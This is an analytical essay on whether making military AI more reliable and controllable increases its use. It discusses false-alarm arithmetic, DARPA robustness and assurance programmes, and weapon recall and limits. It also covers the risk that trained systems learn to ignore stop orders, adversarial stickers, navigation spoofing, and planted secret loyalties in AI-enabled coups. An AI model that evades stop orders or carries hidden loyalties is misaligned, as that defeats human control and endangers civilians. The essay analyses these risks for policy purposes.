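# Does making military AI more reliable and controllable make its use more likely?

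## The worry, the reply and the terms they need

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies have had simple ones for decades. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships, can track an incoming missile and shoot at it without waiting for the crew. Newer designs rely on machine learning. The Kargu-2, a bomb-carrying Turkish quadcopter, uses artificial intelligence (AI) to find and track targets. It may have attacked people autonomously in the Libyan civil war, according to Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021).

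The reliability of learned software is hard to verify. Engineers can check conventional code by tracing its explicit rules, but a neural network learns its behaviour from data, and nobody can tell from its parameters what it will do in a new situation. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), treats this opacity as especially serious in war, where friction and deception are normal. Much AI safety research aims to fix this weakness. Many of the researchers have civilian systems in mind, but their methods also apply to weapons, and the field has long known this. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an early agenda, listed autonomous weapons, autonomous vehicles and trading systems as sources of interest in strong robustness guarantees.

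So it is fair to ask whether success in this research leads armed forces to use autonomous weapons more, and whether that harms more people.

### The worry

People who think so reason in four steps:

1. Research makes AI systems more reliable or easier to control.
2. Commanders and officials place more trust in weapons built on those systems.
3. They issue more of these weapons and attack with them more often.
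4. Total harm rises.

The argument assumes that distrust limits the use of military AI. A brigade commander who suspects that a drone will attack her own trucks won't use it, but will once researchers have given her reason to trust it. In this case, unreliability is the *binding constraint* on the drone's use, meaning the obstacle whose removal would by itself lead to more use. If her brigade also lacks trained operators or permission to fly, making the drone more reliable won't increase its use until the brigade has those too.

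The 2016 agenda quotes a prediction by Weld and Etzioni that society will reject autonomous agents unless it has credible means of making them safe. The agenda cites this as a reason to do the research, but a critic of autonomous weapons can read it as a reason to hesitate. The worry also applies to AI outside war. *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a digest of a report by Critch and Krueger, notes that solving some problems in aligning one AI system with one user could speed up the deployment of powerful AI.

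Aguirre (2020) gives the fullest statement of the worry about weapons in particular, in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons. Aguirre argues that, with both autonomous weapons and advanced AI in general, early versions are dangerous because they are incompetent and later versions because they are competent. He says armed forces badly want to know when a weapon will act and against what, and that fielding one without that knowledge risks unintended consequences. A military customer would therefore pay for predictability. He then argues that small anti-personnel drones are more tempting to use than other weapons of mass destruction because they can pick out particular people and leave the territory intact. The ability to discriminate,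 which sounds like a safety feature, eases the qualms that might otherwise stop a mass killing. He expects a milder effect in ordinary strikes abroad, where lower collateral damage could make a government less reluctant to shoot.

Aguirre's argument is about incentives, and he does not measure how much more often anyone would attack. He does not blame safety research either, though others can infer from his premises that it makes the use of military AI more likely. He proposes an international agreement and hopes that caution about weapons will spread to the rest of AI.

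### The reply

The opposing argument is that armed forces field unreliable weapons anyway, because they fear falling behind or are already at war. When those weapons fail, people die who should not have. On this view, research that makes the weapons more dependable prevents some of those deaths without increasing their use, since the weapons would have been in the field regardless.

The Patriot air-defence missile, a much simpler system than today's AI, illustrates the first half of this chain. CNAS recounts that a software timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud missile at Dhahran in 1991, and 28 American soldiers died. That failure did not stop the military from using Patriot in 2003, when batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. The case is weaker evidence for the second half, because CNAS also says such incidents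 led to decades of investment in testing, and nobody can tell from this history alone how widely armies would have relied on automated air defence without that investment.

The AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* argues that militaries are already deploying AI systems for which there is no evidence of compliance with basic safety-engineering principles. The US Department of War (2026) comes close to making this official policy in its January AI strategy memorandum, where it asks leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Failures are also worse in military use. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) notes that a machine that kills when it works correctly is much more dangerous in an accident than one that does harm only when it malfunctions.

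Both sides accept that research can make military AI more reliable, but they disagree about whether greater trust leads to greater use. Those who raise the worry say that commanders hold back weapons they distrust, so they dispute the claim that the weapons would be deployed anyway. Those who give the reply say that rivalry and battlefield need determine use, and that distrust has little effect.

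Many writers fit neither camp, which is one reason the debate is hard to follow. *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024), from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, argues for more safety work on the ground that a misaligned AI, like a misaligned nuclear missile, is useless until its owner is confident of pointing it in the right direction. This premise implies that alignment adds military value, which is where the worry starts. It is also hard to reconcile with the reply, because a force that understood it would not use misaligned weapons. The missile is only an analogy, though. The center is thinking mostly of future systems cleverer than their trainers, and a cheap attack drone that misses half the time may still be well worth having.

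*On AI Weapons*, a post by the pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum contributor kbog (2019), accepts that unreliability limits the use of military AI but disputes the last step of the worry, that more use leads to more harm. It argues that militaries adopt AI only once it is competent enough for the battlefield. A machine that can tell friendly uniforms from enemy ones can also, on this account, tell enemy uniforms from civilian clothes, so the weapons that reach the field will be tolerably safe for civilians. The inference about clothing fails where fighters wear no uniform, as in most insurgencies.

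### What research can change in a weapon

"Safer" and "better" are too vague for any of these arguments, and five narrower words do the work.

*Reliability* is how often a system does what it is meant to do under stated conditions. A battery that hits nine of ten test targets in clear weather is 90 per cent reliable in those conditions. *Robustness* is how well that reliability holds when conditions change or an enemy interferes, for instance when the same battery faces dust, decoys and jamming.

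*Predictability* is how well an operator can foresee what the system will do, including when it will fail. A drone that always loses its target in fog is unreliable in fog but predictable, so its unit can ground it on foggy days. *Controllability* is how far people can direct, limit, stop or recall the system. For example, an operator can call back a controllable circling munition after a school bus drives into the target area.

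*Alignment* is work to make an AI system pursue the aims that a specified person, group or rule sets for it. To distinguish misalignment from unreliability, CNAS gives the example of a targeting system that has learned to target the wrong things. Making this system more capable makes it better at finding the wrong targets. It may also pass every test if its mistaken aim and the intended one happen to lead to the same choices on the test range. The Pentagon's lexicon, which CNAS cites, defines alignment more broadly, by whether a model represents "human preferences or values", without saying whose. It matters whose aims a weapon pursues, because a drone perfectly aligned with a war criminal would carry out war crimes.

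Improving one of these properties can worsen another. According to Aguirre, once autonomous weapons fight each other, the owner wants the weapon to be predictable, but an enemy who can predict it can beat it. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) calls alignment arguably the most important test of whether a military AI system is ready, and adds that heavy constraints may make the system less effective. Some safety work therefore makes a weapon less attractive to its buyers. Trust in a weapon can also stop reflecting any of the five properties. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists overtrust in AI outputs among the risks of autonomous weapons. A commander who already trusts a weapon too much will not trust it more because engineers have improved it.

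CNAS says that a lack of capability has so far limited the use of AI in national security, and that trust will become the main constraint as models improve. This claim applies more to intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations than to munitions. It is also a forecast, although CNAS attributes part of the early 2026 confrontation between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to differing views on reliability and alignment.

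### What "use" can mean

*Fielding* a weapon means issuing it to forces for operations, whether or not they use it. An army fields attack drones when it hands a thousand of them to its infantry. *Employment* means using a fielded weapon in attacks, as when a company sends twenty of those drones against a trench. *Resort to force* is a government's decision to start or widen a fight, such as a cabinet's vote to strike a neighbour's airfields.

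These can change independently. An army may buy a weapon for deterrence and never fire it, or fire it every day in a war that began for unrelated reasons. Writers often treat evidence about one as if it settled another. The Department of War's memorandum is about speed of fielding and does not address how often a captain will choose the autonomous option over artillery.

Several of the best-known warnings are about the decision to go to war. Common Dreams expects advanced autonomous weapons with built-in "ethical governors" to make wars more frequent, because concern for foreign civilians and for one's own soldiers would do less to restrain states from starting them. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, a position paper from a machine-learning conference, argues that replacing soldiers with machines makes offensive war politically easier.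 Only the effect on concern for foreign civilians depends on the weapon being careful. Even a fairly clumsy machine would keep many of a state's own soldiers out of danger, because it would be sent in their place.

These warnings are based on *risk compensation*, which means behaving more dangerously because the thing one uses has become safer. For example, a patrol with better body armour may take a road it would once have avoided. kbog asks why nobody condemns body armour, since it too reduces the number of soldiers killed in war, and then works out how strong the effect would have to be. If civilians make up half of the dead in a typical war and full automation removed all the military deaths, wars would have to become more than twice as frequent before total deaths rose. If civilians make up three quarters, an increase of more than a third would be enough. This calculation assumes that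 both armies automate. If only one does, the other side's soldiers would still die, so a smaller increase in war would offset the lives saved.

Unreliable weapons can also lead to conflict. The Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* quotes the US National Security Commission on AI, which warned of unintended escalation when systems fail to perform as intended. Better engineering would make war from such failures less likely. The same page cites a RAND wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Making the software more reliable would not reduce that speed.

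### Accidental and intended harm

A *wrongful attack* is an attack on a person or object that is not a lawful, intended target. Some wrongful attacks are accidents, as when the Patriot shot down the Tornado over Iraq. Others are deliberate, as when a militia programs drones to hunt members of an ethnic group and the drones work as ordered. Reliability research can reduce the accidents, but it also makes the militia's killing more efficient.

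Even lawful attacks kill people. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the AI Alignment Problem* (Hartridge and Walker-Munro, 2025) describes the challenge as ensuring that the weapon kills only "the right people". A military lawyer would consider the problem solved if a weapon did this, but a pacifist, or anyone facing an unjust invasion, would count each of those deaths as a harm. Suppose a drone unit makes 100 attacks a month, 20 of them wrongful accidents. Engineers improve the drone, its commanders come to rely on it, and the unit now makes 300 attacks a month, 15 of them wrongful accidents. Accidental harm has fallen by a quarter, while attacks on intended targets have risen from 80 to 285. Whether the research did good depends on how one judges those 285 attacks, and anyone building a formal model of the trade-off has to decide how to count them before calculating a total.

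Someone judging a particular project can work through the disputed steps in order: which property of the weapon the work changes, whether unreliability is keeping that weapon out of use, whether its owners would field it anyway, and what the rules require before they may do so. If the work doesn't change the weapon, or some other obstacle would keep it out of use, the worry does not apply to that project. Otherwise, they still have to estimate how much use would rise and weigh the added attacks against the accidents avoided.

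## Identify what the research changes in the weapon

"AI safety" covers work on several different properties of a weapon, and progress on each can affect the weapon's use differently. A more accurate target-recogniser may lead a commander to send a drone over a town she had kept it away from. A more dependable self-destruct timer on a drone she already flies every day may only prevent a few unintended explosions.

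*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) warns that a project with a safety goal can also raise a model's general abilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure both effects and to prefer methods that improve safety without much changing general abilities. That test helps identify capability work presented as safety work, but it can mislead someone judging a weapon. A recall signal passes the test because it doesn't improve a drone's general abilities, but it may persuade a commander to launch. Hendrycks and Mazeika briefly address the objection that safety work will create a false sense of security and bring earlier deployment. They reply that many companies have no credible safety effort, though the field should watch for the problem later.

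For each property of a weapon, we have to ask what failure the research removes and whether a commander would now assign the weapon missions that she used to withhold.

### Target recognition

A target-recogniser is usually a neural network trained on labelled images from cameras, infrared sensors or radar. It gives each object a score, and the weapon flags the object as a target if the score passes a threshold. Engineers improve the recogniser with more varied images, larger networks or a second sensor. They test it on labelled images kept out of training, and count the targets it missed and the other objects it flagged by mistake (false alarms).

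When targets are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most of a weapon's detections wrong. For example, a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, might over its patrols film 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are lawful targets. If it flags 95 per cent of the targets and 1 per cent of the other 9,900 vehicles, it flags 95 targets and 99 other vehicles, so 51 per cent of the vehicles it flags are not lawful targets. Few commanders would want this munition if it attacked whatever it flagged.

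Now suppose that engineers cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The munition still flags 95 targets, but only about 10 other vehicles, so about 9 per cent of its flags are wrong. A commander who would accept one wrong attack in ten, but not one in two, could now use the weapon. The gain looks small in overall accuracy, which rises only from 98.96 to 99.85 per cent of all vehicles correctly sorted.

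In general, if a share *p* of the vehicles are targets, and the munition flags a share *h* of the targets and a share *f* of everything else, then the wrong share of its flags is

*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *hp*].

With *p* at 1 per cent, the share of flags that are wrong depends almost entirely on *f*. If the engineers had instead raised *h* from 95 to 99 per cent and left false alarms alone, 99 of 198 flags would have been wrong, which is still half. Research that improves recognition may therefore change the weapon greatly or hardly at all, depending on which error it reduces.

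The example treats false alarms as equally likely for all vehicles, but a real recogniser may mistake one particular kind of lorry for a rocket launcher nearly every time. On a road full of those lorries, the munition would perform much worse than its average.

Of the properties discussed here, lower false-alarm rates most clearly widen the range of missions a commander can assign. They do so mainly for targets such as warships and air-defence radars, where the type of object determines whether an attack is lawful. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) objects that autonomous weapons cannot understand subtle clues to what people intend. A recogniser that is better at identifying vehicle types will still flag a tank whose crew is climbing out to surrender.

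Some current drones avoid the problem of rare targets by leaving the choice of target to a person. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes the Bumblebee, a drone in use in Ukraine, which can complete an attack by itself once a human has selected the target. Its software only has to track one vehicle, rather than sort through 10,000. Transformer adds that such weapons are still less accurate than skilled humans. Research that improves tracking makes this kind of drone more useful without bringing it much closer to choosing its own targets.

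### New conditions and deception

The munition's 0.1 per cent error rate was measured on a test set. If the rate rises back to 1 per cent in a place the test set did not cover, half of its flags will be wrong again, and the unit using it may not find out until it inspects the wreckage.

Machine-learning researchers call this brittleness. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* gives the example of a targeting model that learned from forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. It also warns that a developer may train a model on many landscapes but test and tune it only in temperate Europe. The tuning then worsens the model's performance in the tropics without the developer noticing, even though the original training included tropical scenes. Both examples are illustrations from a position paper, which does not measure how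 often such failures happen. The usual remedies are to train on a wider range of scenes, add artificial fog, dust and damage to the images, and test in places that were not used for tuning.

An enemy can also cause the failure on purpose. Matt Turek of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the Pentagon, described a sticker that could make software classify a tank as a school bus (DefenseScoop, *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, 2024). Engineers counter such tricks by training the software on doctored images or by adding other software that looks for the doctoring.

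A defence against the sticker in Turek's example would not protect school buses. Suppose stickers hide 55 of the 95 targets that the improved munition would have flagged. It now flags 40 targets and the same 10 wrong vehicles. A perfect defence would restore 55 attacks on lawful targets and prevent no wrongful ones. Someone could also make a civilian lorry look like a launcher, to waste the enemy's munitions or stage an atrocity, and a defence against that trick would save some civilians. A project on "adversarial robustness" may defend against either trick or both, so its funder should ask which it covers.

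DARPA's main programme on the subject was GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception). DARPA (2019) presented it with a civilian example, a self-driving car that mistook an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit. According to DARPA's *GARD*, existing defences each worked only against particular attacks. DARPA wanted defences against broad categories of attack and more realistic ways of testing them.

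Much of what GARD has released is tools for testing. Its Armory testbed lets researchers run a defence against known attacks, then change the scenario to see whether the result holds (DARPA, 2021). The programme also worked to improve a software library, originally developed outside GARD, for attacking and defending models, and its researchers produced a set of images for studying how well printed patches fool object detectors in real scenes. By March 2024, DefenseScoop reported, DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which could adapt them for military use. The programme was then winding down, with $10 million requested for fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. Turek said it had built "state-of-the-art defenses", but he gave no success rates, and defences that fit that description could still fail often.

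GARD's tools are open to everyone, including carmakers and foreign arms manufacturers. If GARD made weapons more usable, it did so for other armies as well as the one that funded it.

More recent statements suggest that the problem remains. Anthropic said in 2026 that its language model Claude was not yet reliable enough for life-and-death decisions, according to a July press report, The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon*. In the same article, Ryan Gariepy, a founder of Clearpath Robotics who opposes autonomous weapons, says such systems "fail in unexpected ways." Neither statement came with test scores, and both speakers have positions to defend. Language models also fail differently from recognisers. A language model may misread an order or accept a false report, while a recogniser may mistake a lorry for a launcher, so a fix for one may not help with the other.

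Robustness lets a commander send the weapon to deserts, cities and defended fronts where she previously could not rely on it. It can also save lives without increasing use. If her unit trusted the forest results and was going to fly the munition in the desert anyway, desert testing reduces its mistakes or persuades her to ground it.

### Holding fire when uncertain

A recogniser's score is often a poor guide to how likely it is to be right. Engineers call a system *calibrated* if its confidence matches its record, so that about 90 per cent of the vehicles it rates 90 per cent likely to be targets are targets. They can adjust the scores using new labelled images, or train several networks and treat differences between their outputs as a sign of uncertainty. The weapon can then abstain when its confidence is too low, either by holding fire and flying on or by passing the image to a person.

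The first version of the munition made 95 correct flags and 99 wrong ones. If the wrong flags mostly had low confidence, a rule against attacking below a certain score might remove 90 of them, along with 35 of the correct ones. The munition would then attack 60 targets and 9 other vehicles. The wrong share would fall from 51 to 13 per cent, nearly as far as it did with the better recogniser, without any improvement in recognition. However, the munition would miss 35 targets that it would have attacked without the rule.

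The rule can only block attacks, but it can still increase the weapon's use if a commander deploys the weapon because of it. If she had not been flying the earlier version, the rule has led to 69 attacks, 9 of them wrongful. If she was already flying it, the rule has prevented 125 attacks, most of them wrongful.

Calibration can break down in new conditions too, and a recogniser may assign high confidence to a wrong label for a vehicle unlike any in its training data. Researchers therefore also build anomaly detectors, which flag unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that a detector can then trigger a fail-safe. They also compare image models and find that the more accurate ones tend to detect anomalies better, but that researchers can improve detection without much gain in accuracy. By their standard, improving detection is unusually pure safety work, though a commander might value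 it as highly as any other research in this section.

DARPA has tried something similar on real vehicles. DARPA (2017) announced a programme called Assured Autonomy to make driverless vehicles and drones more predictable. Its researchers sought what DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* calls continual assurance, in which engineers gather evidence of safe behaviour during design and software keeps checking the machine's behaviour while it operates. Collins Aerospace and its partners worked on monitors that run alongside a learned component and on limits to how far that component may adapt in use.

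After 18 months DARPA reported three sets of trials, in DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020):

- On a small test aircraft, the software detected an obstacle during taxiing and steered round it. When something obscured the camera feed, it stopped the aircraft until it could go on safely.
- On an army buggy, HRL Laboratories used mathematical models to work out when a neural network was unsafe to rely on, and a monitor measured how far the vehicle strayed from the model. The buggy had to follow a planned path and avoid obstacles.
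- An undersea vehicle inspected structures on the seafloor without a map. It needed only basic guidance where operators would previously have written detailed instructions, and it did in one mission what would typically take several.

The trials did not involve choosing targets, and the programme's manager said the technology needed more work before real-world deployment. DARPA has since put the resulting tools on a public website. The trials still show how assurance can widen use, since the undersea vehicle took on more of the mission with less supervision. They also show how much a safe response depends on the machine. An aircraft on a taxiway can stop, but a munition low on battery has to land, crash or attack something.

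In the 2020 account, DARPA wrote that without assurances there is limited trust in learning systems, and that this impedes their adoption for critical defence purposes. The first half of the worry about safety research is that it will increase adoption, which DARPA hoped for and gave as a reason to fund it. DARPA reported no figures on whether any unit went on to use a vehicle more.

### Abort and recall

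A weapon that people can call off needs a radio link that the enemy cannot easily jam or imitate, software that carries out a stop order at every stage of the attack, and a rule for what to do when the link fails. Testers order aborts at different moments, with and without jamming, and record how many succeed and how long each takes. For learned systems, researchers also study whether training that rewards finishing the mission might teach a system to avoid or ignore a stop order. This is a serious question for planning software but hardly arises for a simple munition.

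A recall function lets a commander stop an attack that was right at launch but has since become wrong, for instance because a ceasefire has begun. It may also encourage the launch, because she can send the munition on a doubtful report and decide later whether to strike, which she cannot do with an artillery shell.

The protection a recall offers depends on how much time people have. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* describes a hypothetical weapon that picks a lethal target from faulty sensor data when its operator cannot override it in time. If the loitering munitions in the example produce their 194 flags within an hour and one operator must check them all, she has under 19 seconds for each. With the better recogniser, which produces 105 flags, she has 34 seconds. She catches more mistakes if her commander leaves her the extra time. The commander could instead give her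 almost twice as many munitions to watch, and then she catches no more than before and the unit makes more attacks.

The rule for what the munition does when it loses contact has a larger effect on use. If it must abort, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer, and commanders will keep it out of jammed areas. If it continues alone, they can use it there, but nobody can call it back. Making the link harder to jam and making the munition able to operate without it both widen the range of missions, but only the first preserves the ability to recall it. Both might appear in a budget as work on "resilience".

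### Limits on area, time and target type

Designers can also confine a weapon to a set area, make it shut down after an hour, or allow it to attack only radars. Limits on area and time are mostly ordinary code, so engineers can check the rules line by line and then test them in flight. But the limits still depend on sensors. An enemy who feeds the weapon false satellite-navigation signals can cause it to operate outside the permitted area, and a limit on target type is only as reliable as the software that recognises targets.

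A limit prevents attacks outside its bounds and cannot add any within them, but it may still make use more likely by confining the weapon to places where targets are less rare. If a commander restricts the original munition, with its 1 per cent false-alarm rate, to a stretch of front where 1,000 of 10,000 vehicles are lawful targets, it flags 950 targets and 90 other vehicles, so about 9 per cent of its flags are wrong. The restriction helps the commander as much as a tenfold cut in false alarms would.

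A tight limit can therefore make a mediocre weapon acceptable. The Harpy, an Israeli munition from the late 1980s that homes in on radar signals, is an old example. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* groups it with earlier weapons that behave predictably because their tracking functions are simple. The Harpy's makers restricted it to one kind of target, which emits a signal it can follow. This helped make the weapon practical when no computer could have distinguished a tank from other vehicles in traffic.

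A munition with a low and robust false-alarm rate is more useful on nearly every mission. Limits on where a munition may operate don't carry over to new missions in this way, because a munition that is acceptable only inside a set area remains unacceptable outside it. This should reassure people who worry that the research makes use more likely. However, a limit is usually a setting, and a government under pressure can enlarge the area within hours.

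### Obedience, and to whom

Obedience matters for systems that take orders in words and work out the details themselves, but means little for a munition with a fixed target list. Transformer reports that the Pentagon opened a $100 million prize challenge in 2026 for one such system, a drone swarm under voice control. An officer might tell a swarm to hold a bridge and let refugees cross, and the software would have to infer what counts as holding and who counts as a refugee.

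The main technique, which comes from language models, is to have people rate a model's answers and train the model towards those they prefer. This removes failures in which a system follows the literal wording of an order against its evident purpose. Testers look for such failures by giving the system ambiguous or conflicting orders in simulation. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that users prefer cleverer models, so training on their preferences for everyday tasks can also make a model more capable in general. A system that understands what its commander means can take on more kinds of mission, so this work widens use more than most research on reliability and control.

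Aligning a weapon to its commander does not settle what happens when she gives an order she should not give. DARPA's ASIMOV programme addresses a closely related problem. It is developing benchmarks for the ethical performance of autonomous weapons, but it builds no weapons. In its solicitation, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), DARPA asks contractors to turn the Pentagon's five principles for responsible AI into measurable scores. Contractors write simulators that generate combat scenes, rate each scene for ethical difficulty, and score how well a targeting algorithm behaves in it. DARPA judges the benchmarks by how many scenarios and algorithms they can assess, and by how much a score changes when the scene changes slightly.

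The solicitation refers to the law of war and the rules of engagement, and it calls adherence to the commander's intent a "key facet" of the programme. In most operations, the commander's intent is consistent with the law and the rules. But a benchmark that rewards obedience needs a way to score a system that refuses an unlawful order.

ASIMOV also rests on an explicit theory of how benchmarks affect use. DARPA compares ASIMOV's benchmarks to the technical standards that came before the spread of Bluetooth and wifi, and says that similar standards for autonomy would be critical to autonomy's "wider acceptance". A benchmark changes what buyers know about a weapon without changing the weapon itself. An accurate one could just as well show that a popular system is worse than its users thought and lead them to withdraw it.

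DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts for its ASIMOV programme that December, and the programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don’t know if what we’re trying to do is even possible." One contract, for $8 million, went to the company CoVar in October, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing*. The solicitation set a length of two years, so CoVar's work would end in about October 2026. DARPA's programme page, *ASIMOV*, describes aims but no results. Meanwhile, the policies the programme builds on have become less certain. Human Rights Watch says that the Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum apparently dropped the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over force, and The Spokesman-Review reported in July that officials were rewriting the policy on autonomous weapons.

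The most serious objection to obedient machines is that they could replace soldiers who might refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that even dictators have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and that this need restrains them. In August 1991, members of a Soviet special-forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. If machines can do the soldiers' work, a leader no longer needs their consent. The paper describes three dangers: AI systems loyal to a head of state or other leader, systems with secret loyalties planted by an insider, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful AI. A weapon perfectly aligned with its commander is an example of the first.

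They write about the seizure of power at home, but their argument applies to any order that soldiers might refuse, such as firing on a crowd. Possible refusal is a restraint on the use of force separate from unreliability. A commander may hold back a drone because it might fail, or an infantry company because it might refuse. Research on obedience weakens both restraints, because it makes the drone dependable and lets it do the company's job.

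An order that needs fewer people to carry it out is less likely to meet a refusal. If each person who received an unlawful order had a 2 per cent chance of refusing it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one refusal would be about 98 per cent for an order that needed 200 soldiers and about 10 per cent for one that needed five drone operators. Real refusals are not independent, since people take courage or fear from one another, and a single refusal rarely stops an operation. But each person who must take part can also delay the operation, leak it or testify about it. Michael Horowitz, a defence official under President Biden, told The Spokesman-Review that human responsibility for force never goes away under Pentagon policy, though the last point at which a human exercises it changes. That may be true even if far fewer humans have a say.

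Soldiers' refusal to obey is a weaker safeguard than the Soviet example suggests. Soldiers have carried out many massacres under orders, and have committed others against orders, out of rage or fear. A machine without those emotions would avoid the second kind of crime. Whether obedient machines would make things better or worse depends on whether bad commanders or bad soldiers cause more of the killing, which surely varies from one army to another.

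Some researchers want AI systems to retain some ability to refuse orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when their users order otherwise. They are especially concerned about agents that act for governments, and they compare an agent that is loyal but willing to break the law to a henchman. Under their proposal, the law would place duties directly on AI agents without treating them as legal persons. Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend that military systems follow the law and refuse to help in a coup.

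A weapon designed to follow the law of war would often have to make judgments about which competent lawyers disagree, such as whether the civilian deaths from an attack are excessive for the military gain, and a munition with a camera has little of the information it would need. An army of such weapons could obey every rule about targets and still fight an illegal war of aggression, as human soldiers can. A leader who controls the courts or the legislature can also change which orders are legal. And an enemy who learns which signs make the weapon hold fire will copy them, for example by painting red crosses on roofs.

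Armed forces may reject such weapons for that last reason alone, in which case the proposal would reduce use. It could also increase use, because government lawyers and allied states might approve a weapon that refuses unlawful orders when they would have blocked one that obeys every order. Commanders could then use it in any lawful attack. The protection lasts only as long as the owner leaves it in place. A government that holds the model's parameters can retrain the model to obey unlawful orders, so the proposal needs an outside party with the access and authority to check that it has not done so.

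## Find out whether unreliability is what holds the weapon back

Commanders leave weapons unused for many reasons, most of them unrelated to reliability. A missile may be too expensive to waste, lawyers may object to it, or nobody may have worked out how to use it in combat. Anyone who expects a research project to increase a weapon's use therefore has to show that unreliability is what holds it back.

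### How to test for it

Nobody can directly observe whether unreliability is holding a weapon back, because that depends on what commanders would have done with a more reliable one. One source of evidence is the record of what officials said when they held the weapon back. A reason given at the time by someone who could have approved the weapon is better evidence than a recollection decades later or a manufacturer's account of why its product didn't sell.

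Whether units used the weapon after the repair is usually better evidence than what anyone said. If they began using it soon after engineers fixed the fault, while the war and the aircraft stayed the same, the fault was probably the constraint. If they still didn't use it, something else was holding it back.

We then have to ask whether any of the other obstacles, such as law, cost, doctrine, communications or politics, would alone have prevented the weapon's use. Comparing it with a similar weapon that lacks the fault can help. If the same force freely uses a second missile that costs as much and is launched from the same ships, then neither the cost nor the ships prevented the use of the first. If two obstacles would each have been enough to prevent use, neither is binding, because removing one leaves the other in place.

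### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

The US Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile searched for its own targets. A ship or submarine would fire it over the horizon, towards a place where a Soviet ship might be, and the missile would fly a search pattern and attack what its radar found. *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, calls it the first operational fully autonomous weapon. It was in service from 1982 to 1994, but the Navy never fired it in combat.

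Bryan McGrath, a retired officer who trained on the missile, told Scharre it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire." The missile could fly beyond the range of the ship's own sensors, so a helicopter or patrol aircraft had to find the target first, and the target could move before the missile arrived. The missile could search for it but could not reliably tell an enemy warship from a merchant vessel. The risk of hitting the wrong ship might have been acceptable in an all-out war with the Soviet navy, but in anything less, a captain was unlikely to get permission to fire.

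A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. The U.S. Naval Institute (2016) gives the Tomahawk a top cruising speed of 560 mph, or about 490 knots. The anti-ship version had an effective range of about 250 nautical miles, according to Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a blog post that draws on the naval historian Norman Friedman. A shot at full range therefore took about half an hour, during which a warship steaming at 30 knots could travel 15 nautical miles in any direction. The position report could also be up to an hour old at launch, which raises the distance to as much as 45 nautical miles. The search area grows with the square of that distance, so it could be up to nine times larger, or about 6,400 square nautical miles. If merchant ships were evenly spread, the missile would find up to nine times as many.

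Naval Gazing also describes a simulation from the 1980s in which 17 of 139 missiles hit the intended ship, 53 hit other Soviet ships and 8 hit neutral ones. The Navy had wanted 90 per cent to hit the intended ship, but only 12 per cent did. The 53 hits on other Soviet ships would have been welcome in a full-scale war, but any one of them could have started a war during a crisis.

Both the testimony and the simulation point to poor targeting. But a simpler explanation for why nobody fired the missile is that the war with the Soviet navy never came. Naval Gazing adds that the Navy quickly discarded the missile after the Cold War and converted its stock to attack targets on land.

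The Navy launched 297 land-attack Tomahawks in the 1991 Gulf War, and American and British vessels fired 802 into Iraq in 2003, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Neither price nor a general dislike of cruise missiles can therefore have held back the anti-ship version. However, the land-attack missile flew to fixed places that people had chosen before launch, and the wars of those years offered many more targets on land than at sea. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison whether captains would have fired at ships if they had trusted the missile to find the right one.

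McGrath wanted a datalink rather than a cleverer missile. The ship could then send the missile new information in flight, and he said that "confidence in employing that weapon would dramatically increase." The arithmetic supports this. If the missile gets an update on the target's position five minutes before it arrives, the target can move only 2.5 nautical miles in that time, and the area to search shrinks to about 20 square nautical miles.

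The Navy had such a link for years before using it against ships. The Block IV Tomahawk, which crews can redirect by satellite, entered service in 2004, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. *Networking enables Tomahawk to hit moving target* (C4ISRNet, 2015) reported that one of these missiles hit a moving ship in January 2015 using updates from a surveillance aircraft. In fiscal 2021 the Navy was still developing its new anti-ship version, the Maritime Strike Tomahawk. If distrust of the targeting had been the only obstacle, the Navy would have had little reason to wait so long. The lack of an enemy fleet worth attacking probably explains much of the delay.

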